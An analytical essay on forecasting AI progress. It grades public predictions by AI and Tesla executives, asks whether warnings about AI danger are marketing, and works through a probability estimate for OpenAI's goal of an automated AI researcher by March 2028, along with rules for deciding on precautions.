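|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed, on most readings |
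| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Missed for most jobs, arguable for programming |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models work alone "for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, missed at 80% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own definition |
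| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open, but behind schedule |
| Musk, 2015 | "complete autonomy" for Teslas within two years | 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, July 2025 | Driverless taxis for "about half the population of the US" | End of 2025 | Missed |

Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, but a photo caption in Fortune (2025) said flatly that it would. He didn't say whose code he meant. Seven months later, Redwood Research estimated that AI was writing about half of the code merged into shared code bases at Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole might have been near it if single-use scripts were also counted. The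 software industry as a whole was much further off. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

Amodei didn't concede that his forecast had missed. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research objected to this more than to the forecast itself. That seems right, since a forecaster can correct for a speaker's optimism more easily than for an inflated account of how the speaker's predictions turned out. Still, the forecast was early rather than silly, as Anthropic was reporting by May 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code.

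One miss shouldn't destroy a forecaster's reputation. Redwood Research interprets Amodei's words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of the miss that occurred. A sceptic who gave the forecast a 20% chance of coming true would have given a miss 80%. The miss should therefore multiply the odds that the sceptic is the better judge by 80/35, or about 2.3, which is noticeable but far from decisive.

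In his *Reflections*, Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, considers this prediction a clear failure. He describes an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He grants that agents had become impressive at programming, so the verdict on Altman's claim depends on whether one profession counts as the workforce. Most readers in January 2025 would have expected agents to be useful for more than programming, and OpenAI's head of product had promised help with paperwork and hotel bookings.

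The successes also depend on definitions. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" was easy to meet. Clark describes a team of mathematicians who ran a Google model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought mildly interesting, and that is enough to make the forecast right. Schrittwieser's forecast of a full working day was right if a model only has to succeed half the time, since Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours by the spring. Its 80% time horizon was about three hours, which is less than a working day.

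### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote on its website that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but in the formal White House submission that the page summarises, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The first wording sounds like a probability above 50%, while the second might mean 25%. At the Council on Foreign Relations the following week, Amodei forecast two to four years with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence", a range that extends to 2029.

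The developer describes the system in unusual detail, as one that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer the way a person does, works alone for days or weeks, and operates laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. In late 2025, Redwood Research turned this description into a test: the forecast fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Redwood Research gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

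Redwood Research also worked out the milestones that AI agents should reach along the way if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, they should have been completing most engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months. To compare this with METR's figures, Redwood Research halves the benchmark time horizon, which reduces GPT-6 Astra's from a working week to about 20 hours. That is between the milestones for March 2026 (a day) and June (two weeks), so the best models are three to six months behind a schedule that requires faster progress every month. OpenAI's agents, which completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October, look even further behind.

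A failure would be weaker evidence than a success. If Anthropic meant 50%, failure would favour Redwood Research's judgement over Anthropic's by 94 to 50, a factor of 1.9, while success would favour Anthropic's by 50 to 6, a factor of more than eight.

### Self-driving cars

Musk's record shows what happens to the ratio when someone makes nearly the same forecast every year. After the 2015 claim, he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help by the end of 2017. According to Electrek, it never took place. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) says his dates have been off for about a decade. He made the forecast about half the American population just after Tesla had started a small taxi service in Austin. Almost a year later, Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026)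 reported that the company was nowhere near meeting that forecast.

A person who says "this year" every year would say it whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his statement should neither raise nor lower the forecaster's estimate. Elon Musk repeatedly missed his dates for driverless cars, but in 2026 he said that Tesla was running cars without a safety monitor in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to CBT News' *Elon Musk predicts self-driving domination within a decade* (2026). If so, driverless cars now exist on a small scale, and people who concluded from his missed dates that they were impossible were wrong.

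### How the choice of sample biases the score

These eight claims are famous or convenient ones, so a hit rate calculated from them would be unreliable. Taylor's collection has the same weakness, as she points out. People who make striking forecasts about the next year mostly expect striking things to happen. Of the 12 forecasts about 2025 that she grades, one came true and one partly did. The one that came true was from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no AI would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks.

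Timing adds to this bias, because the forecasts that have come due in any year include all those with the most optimistic timelines, while many with more cautious ones are still open. Journalists are also more likely to write about a missed deadline than about a forecast that came true and now seems obvious. Suppose an executive makes 20 forecasts and half come true. A collector who finds eight of the ten misses but only two of the ten hits will report a success rate of 20%. The company's press office tends to collect the hits instead, and might report 80% from the same 20 forecasts.

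Fixing the rule for collecting forecasts before looking at how they turned out would solve this problem. Hudson Labs (2026) comes closer with its list of 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between 2019 and 2026, each checked against its deadline. No one seems to have published a comparable list for the heads of the AI companies. It would also help if forecasters graded themselves in public. The AI Futures Project did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and reported that AI's contribution to software research was behind the pace of its scenario, mostly because the project had overestimated that contribution at the start.

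### Is the talk of danger marketing?

The marketing theory holds that the warnings benefit the people who give them. A product that might end the world sounds worth paying for. Talk of superintelligence also draws attention away from ordinary failures. The Sydney professors complain that it can make a security lapse, such as the Hugging Face break-in, "sound like an awakening". The biggest claims are also the vaguest. Within a few months in 2026, Musk and Altman both said that the singularity had arrived, and Demis Hassabis said humanity was in its "foothills". Marcus replied that "none of them has actually defined what they mean", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the talk "made up". Developers also have a record of predicting dates that proved too early, and one chief executive called a missed forecast "absolutely true". Together, these points give critics a strong case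 for ignoring all such statements.

Huang has interests too, since he sells the chips and would lose money if governments took the danger seriously. Other critics of the companies don't hold the marketing theory. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d’Ancona (2026) accuses the company of "pious claims", but his charge of hypocrisy depends on the danger being real, because he complains that the company's trillion-dollar share sale and the pace of the technology bring a catastrophe closer.

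Others think outsiders have been slow to believe accurate warnings. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues expected them to earn billions of dollars and help write code within five years, which they now do. He told Patel that progress since their interview three years earlier had gone about as he expected, give or take "a year or two".

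Careful sceptics have had to revise their forecasts more. When Redwood Research dismissed Anthropic's forecast in late 2025, it extended METR's trend to predict that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take people 16 hours with 50% reliability, and three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview reached both levels in the spring, more than half a year early. Zvi Mowshowitz asked forecasters who changed their minds only in November whether they had needed "three people from METR" to believe the companies.

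Clark's essay is harder to explain as marketing because he argues from public data. He puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. In one test he cites, models speed up the training of a small language model. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. On a benchmark for reproducing published research, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. He also includes contrary evidence, such as that AI systems recover only about half of the improvement that human researchers get from training small models further. Clark chose the evidence and works for Anthropic, but anyone can check it, so a forecaster should weigh the argument and give almost no extra weight to who made it.

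### Evidence that would settle it

The two theories predict different things about what companies say in private. If the warnings are marketing, internal documents should be calmer than public ones. In the only comparison available, METR read both versions of Anthropic's August report and found the internal one less calm. Emails released in court would provide more evidence, and Altman's email shows that they can also embarrass a company.

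The theories also imply different patterns of error. A marketer's predicted dates always stay a year or two away, as Musk's did. An impatient forecaster who sees the trend correctly will predict dates that are too early, but by less as the event approaches, and will sometimes predict one that is too late. Amodei's forecast about code was several months too early for his own company and much further off for everyone else, and his forecast about powerful AI will probably also prove too early. This fits a sincere optimist somewhat better than a marketer, but three forecasts are too few to distinguish them with any confidence.

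For OpenAI's date of March 2028, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems fair for the announcement alone. The acts of 2026 might justify a ratio of 2, which would raise a 20% prior to 33%. A ratio of 4 would require a record of meeting precise goals that outsiders had defined in advance, and no AI developer has such a record yet.

Anthropic has forecast that "powerful AI", which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that if the forecast proved wrong, the company would put off admitting it until long after the evidence was in. If no such system exists by spring 2027, one test of Anthropic's candour will be whether it says plainly that the forecast was wrong or redefines "powerful AI".

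## Combining the estimates: a worked forecast

OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 suits a worked forecast, partly because the company publishes so much about how its agents perform. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. The forecast below illustrates the method. Most of its inputs are assumptions, and readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the arithmetic.

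### One definition

Two descriptions of the goal set a higher bar than OpenAI's own wording. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the goal to mean an AI that handles entire research projects by itself, and Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions.

This forecast concerns the claim that, by 31 March 2028, a system inside OpenAI will complete at least half of a fixed list of research projects, each of which would take a skilled researcher a month (167 hours). The projects are ones that OpenAI wants done, not benchmark tasks. People choose them and give guidance once a week. The agents cost no more than $500,000 per project, and an outside evaluator with access to the logs judges the results.

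This adds a cost limit and a stricter judge to the loose reading from earlier. The stricter judge matters because work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar reports. The cost limit probably won't decide the outcome, since an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile already used about that much in October (21 working days at $23,000 a day).

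The claim doesn't cover choosing research questions because there is almost no data on that. OpenAI wrote in September that high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output. One of its researchers, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, thinks people are still better at picking ideas but isn't at all sure how long that will last.

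The forecast is conditional on OpenAI working at full speed. For this forecast, that condition fails if, before the deadline, a slowdown delays the company's work by more than 60 days.

### A range from each part

OpenAI's success rates imply that its agents had an unaided 50% time horizon of 133 minutes in October 2026, doubling every five months. How far that horizon has to grow depends on how much the weekly guidance helps. The agents would need a horizon of one working week, 4.2 doublings away, if a person could fix every error once a week, and the full month, 6.2 doublings away, if the guidance didn't help at all. The doubling time could be as short as the 3.6 months METR measures on its own tasks, or as long as METR's original estimate of seven months.

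The five-month doubling time comes from March to October 2026, when AI was already helping OpenAI's researchers. Multiplying that pace by METR's 1.9 would count this help twice, and the 1.9 is for a different company. The forecaster needs the ratio of the average pace from now until the deadline to the pace from March to October. In one run of their model, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, a rise of about 40% in six months. OpenAI has reported much less acceleration than that. METR warned, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up since. The forecaster can assume a factor between 0.85 and 1.7. The low end allows for the return to a slower pace that *METR Time Horizons* predicted.

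OpenAI's success rates already include most of its internal lead. They leave out only models that few of its researchers were using in October, so we assume an extra lead of zero to three months.

Published expert forecasts would put the probability of this claim at about 10% to 70%, though that range is an assumption because none of the experts answered this exact question. The AI Futures forecasters are at the upper end. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which Lifland and colleagues describe as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. That milestone is much harder to reach than the one in this claim. The calculation leaves out the experts' dates because most of these forecasts use evidence that the trend and the acceleration range already include. It does account for their doubts about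 whether known methods can do the job at all, by assuming an 85% chance that those methods can.

OpenAI's announcement adds little to the forecast, because the trend already includes the success rates behind it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman calling these goals the "core thrust of our research program". That is evidence of effort, which the full-speed condition already assumes. We assume a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the announcement.

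| Assumption | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 5 months | 3.6 months |
| Pace compared with March–October 2026 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Extra internal lead | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| Chance that known methods are enough | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio for OpenAI's word | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

### The calculation

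The middle values give a date:

months needed = 5.2 × 5 / 1.2 − 1 = 20.7

Counting from mid-October 2026, that is early July 2028, about three months after the deadline.

To get a probability, treat the first three rows as independent 80% ranges. Because these inputs multiply and divide, their uncertainties combine as ratios. The number of doublings could be off by a factor of about 1.2, and the doubling time and the pace by about 1.4 each. In logarithms:

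√(0.19² + 0.33² + 0.35²) = 0.52

Together, these estimates could be off by a factor of 1.68 (e^0.52) in either direction, so the 80% range runs from 12 to 35 months, or from October 2027 to September 2029. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, OpenAI has a 35% chance of reaching its goal by the end of March 2028. Multiplying by the 85% chance that known methods are enough gives 30%, and counting OpenAI's announcement as evidence raises that to 34%.

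The independence assumption has little effect on the probability. If doublings are slow, AI may also fail to speed up research. A correlation of 0.5 between the two raises the forecast only to 36%, though it widens the 80% range to between 11 and 39 months.

### Why not average the parts?

The internal lead and the acceleration are corrections to a trend, so neither gives a probability without it. This is a problem for the simpler method of getting a probability from each part and taking a weighted average. The trend alone gives 8%, the trend with the lead gives 11%, and the trend with the acceleration gives 25%. The average of these is 15%, half the 30% that the model gives when it applies both corrections, because averaging counts the trend three times and dilutes each correction.

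Averaging makes more sense for rival models of the same question. Suppose a colleague distrusts OpenAI's success rates, builds her own model from other data and gets 50%. If the forecaster gives her model a quarter of the weight, the combined forecast is 38%.

When a forecast relies on a single model, a mistake in the model's structure affects every result. In November, Lifland and colleagues applied METR's finding to their existing model by keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those histories was February 2027. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the histories had reached that speed-up. A result that surprising suggests the model may be wrong, and the group lists several ways it might be. If it is wrong, the few histories that matched aren't necessarily a good guide to what comes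 next.

### Many forecasts, one report

In late 2026, many of the methods used to forecast AGI were not independent of one another. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the forecasts deserve more trust because several independent methods have all moved towards earlier dates.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. A chart that Anthropic published of how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and self-reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. A simple model by Tom Davidson gave some time in 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group says METR's report influenced it more than any other source, and two of the methods rely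 on what one company and its staff report about themselves.

Tadepalli gives an even clearer example. He and METR's Ajeya Cotra each wrote an explainer showing that help from AI could account for all of Anthropic's acceleration. Someone who read both might have thought that two analysts had confirmed the result, but both used the same very weak evidence, the 12-fold speed-up from the company's Slack polls. Tadepalli has since changed his mind.

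The remedy is to count each piece of evidence once, however many people cite it:

pooled odds = prior odds × factor for the shared evidence × each forecaster's own factor

Suppose five forecasters all moved from 20% to 45% in November, each multiplying the odds by 3.27. If we treat their updates as independent, we multiply the original odds by 3.27 five times and get 99%. If all five moved only because of METR's report, the combined forecast is still 45%. If the report multiplies the odds by 3 and each forecaster also had independent private evidence that multiplies them by 1.09, the combined forecast is 54%.

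Nobody knows these factors exactly, but a forecaster can ask each person what they would have said if METR had published nothing. Their answers at least show who has evidence of their own. She should also remember that if METR is wrong about Anthropic, all five are wrong together.

### Removing the condition

The 34% is OpenAI's chance if nothing slows it down. Fast progress makes a slowdown more likely, so it is safer to treat fast and slow progress separately. We assume that the two are equally likely. We also assume that OpenAI's chance at full speed is 58% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, which averages to 34%, and that the chance of a slowdown of more than 60 days is 45% if progress is fast and 15% if it is slow, which averages to 30%.

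Losing four months would roughly halve the chance of success in the model, so use 29% and 5% for the futures with a slowdown:

0.5 × (0.55 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.29) + 0.5 × (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.05) = 0.27

The forecast is therefore 34% if nothing slows OpenAI down and 27% once a slowdown is allowed for.

Halving may be too pessimistic, because a developer can move its chips to other work. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of that drop. But this was only one week, and work on weaker models may be worth less.

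### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one middle value at a time. The last row starts from the unconditional 27%, and the others start from the conditional 34%.

| Input | Change | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Projects as clean as METR's benchmark tasks | 87% |
| Definition | No weekly guidance | 20% |
| Definition | Year-long programmes, 80% success, no guidance | Under 1% |
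| Success rate | 80% instead of 50% | 6% |
| Doubling time | 3.6 or 7 months instead of 5 | 61% or 11% |
| Acceleration | 1.7 or 0.85 instead of 1.2 | 62% or 11% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 10% or 60% instead of 30% | 32% or 20% |

The definition matters most by far. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on clean tasks is about a working week and needs to double only once more, so OpenAI would almost certainly succeed if known methods are enough. Two people who give 87% and 20% may therefore disagree only about what the projects are like and how often someone checks on the agents.

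The 6% estimate for a higher success rate is probably too high because it assumes that the 80% horizon also doubles every five months. OpenAI's figures from March to October suggest a doubling time closer to 19 months, which would put the chance near zero.

The doubling time and the acceleration have almost the same effect because the model divides one by the other. Pauses matter least, even though they got much of the attention this autumn. With only 16 months left, a slowdown can't do much to lower a probability that is already about one in three.

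### What to watch until June 2027

The next table lists results that should move the forecast by the end of May 2027. The thresholds are also assumptions. Those in the first two rows are based on what each figure would be if the doubling time were 3.6 or 7 months.

| Observation | Latest figure | Raises the forecast | Lowers it | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' unaided success on four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 35% (October) | 54% or more in April | 44% or less in April | OpenAI, in its research acceleration updates |
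| 50% time horizon of the best model released by March | About 40 hours | Over 125 hours | Under 75 hours | METR |
| Best score on the ECI by March | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 176 or more | 170 or less | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's pace compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 | 2.5 or more | 1.4 or less | Anthropic or METR |
| Share of team headcount OpenAI's researchers would trade for agents | 40% | 60% or more | 25% or less | OpenAI |
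| Days OpenAI loses to new pauses | 25 in 2026 | Fewer than 10 | More than 60 | OpenAI |

The first row deserves the most weight because it measures almost the same thing as the claim. But only ten percentage points separate a good result from a bad one, and a change in which jobs researchers hand over could move the figure by that much. Even a result of 54% should therefore move the forecast only part of the way from 34% to 61%.

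Evidence about Anthropic's pace may arrive first, in the analysis the company promised in November. It would be stronger evidence on whether AI can speed up a developer than on OpenAI in particular. METR and Epoch AI both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so if their figures rise together, a forecaster shouldn't count them as two independent signs of progress.

### From a forecast to a decision

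A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking when the probability p of the loss satisfies:

p > C / L

If a loss would be twenty times the cost of preventing it, a probability above 5% is enough to justify paying to prevent it. For example, a company might spend $1 billion protecting its models from theft to prevent $20 billion of damage.

The probability in this rule is the chance of the loss, not the chance that OpenAI builds the system. Suppose an automated researcher, once built, has a 20% chance of leading to the loss. Multiplying this by the 27% forecast gives 5.4%, so the precaution is only just worth taking. If the loss were a hundred times the cost, the threshold would fall to 1%, and anyone who gave OpenAI more than a 5% chance of success should take the precaution. Much of the disagreement about the forecast would then not affect the decision.

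A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. It shouldn't use the 27%, because that figure already allows for the possibility that it will impose one.

Precautions can also fail. If one works only half the time, the threshold doubles, and the $1 billion in the example is no longer worth spending. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known failure of this kind. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the people planning for it hadn't anticipated that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

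C should also include the harm done by false alarms. At 5.4%, the precaution will prove unnecessary about 19 times in 20, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and people who have sat through several false alarms may ignore the next one. Any benefits the precaution delays belong in C too. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could help solve alignment, and a forecaster who finds that plausible has to count that benefit.

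The size of the loss is harder to agree on than its probability. Someone who includes human extinction can make L so large that the rule justifies almost any precaution against almost any risk, and so no longer helps anyone choose. It is then more useful to compare how much different precautions reduce the danger for the same money.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to plan without relying on a probability. They propose rating what a government can do against a wide range of crises, then choosing measures that help in many of them, along with cheap protection against the worst. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, the score for mobilising institutions fell almost to zero and restricting the use of AI systems ranked first.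 They had rated only 13 of 65 measures, so the rankings are tentative. Their approach suits a government that has to prepare for many dangers at once, but the government still needs some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend and how soon.

Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on observations that would make planners rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action, so planners should also agree on who decides. For example, a government could commit now to requiring stronger protection against model theft within 30 days of METR reporting a 50% time horizon above 125 hours.
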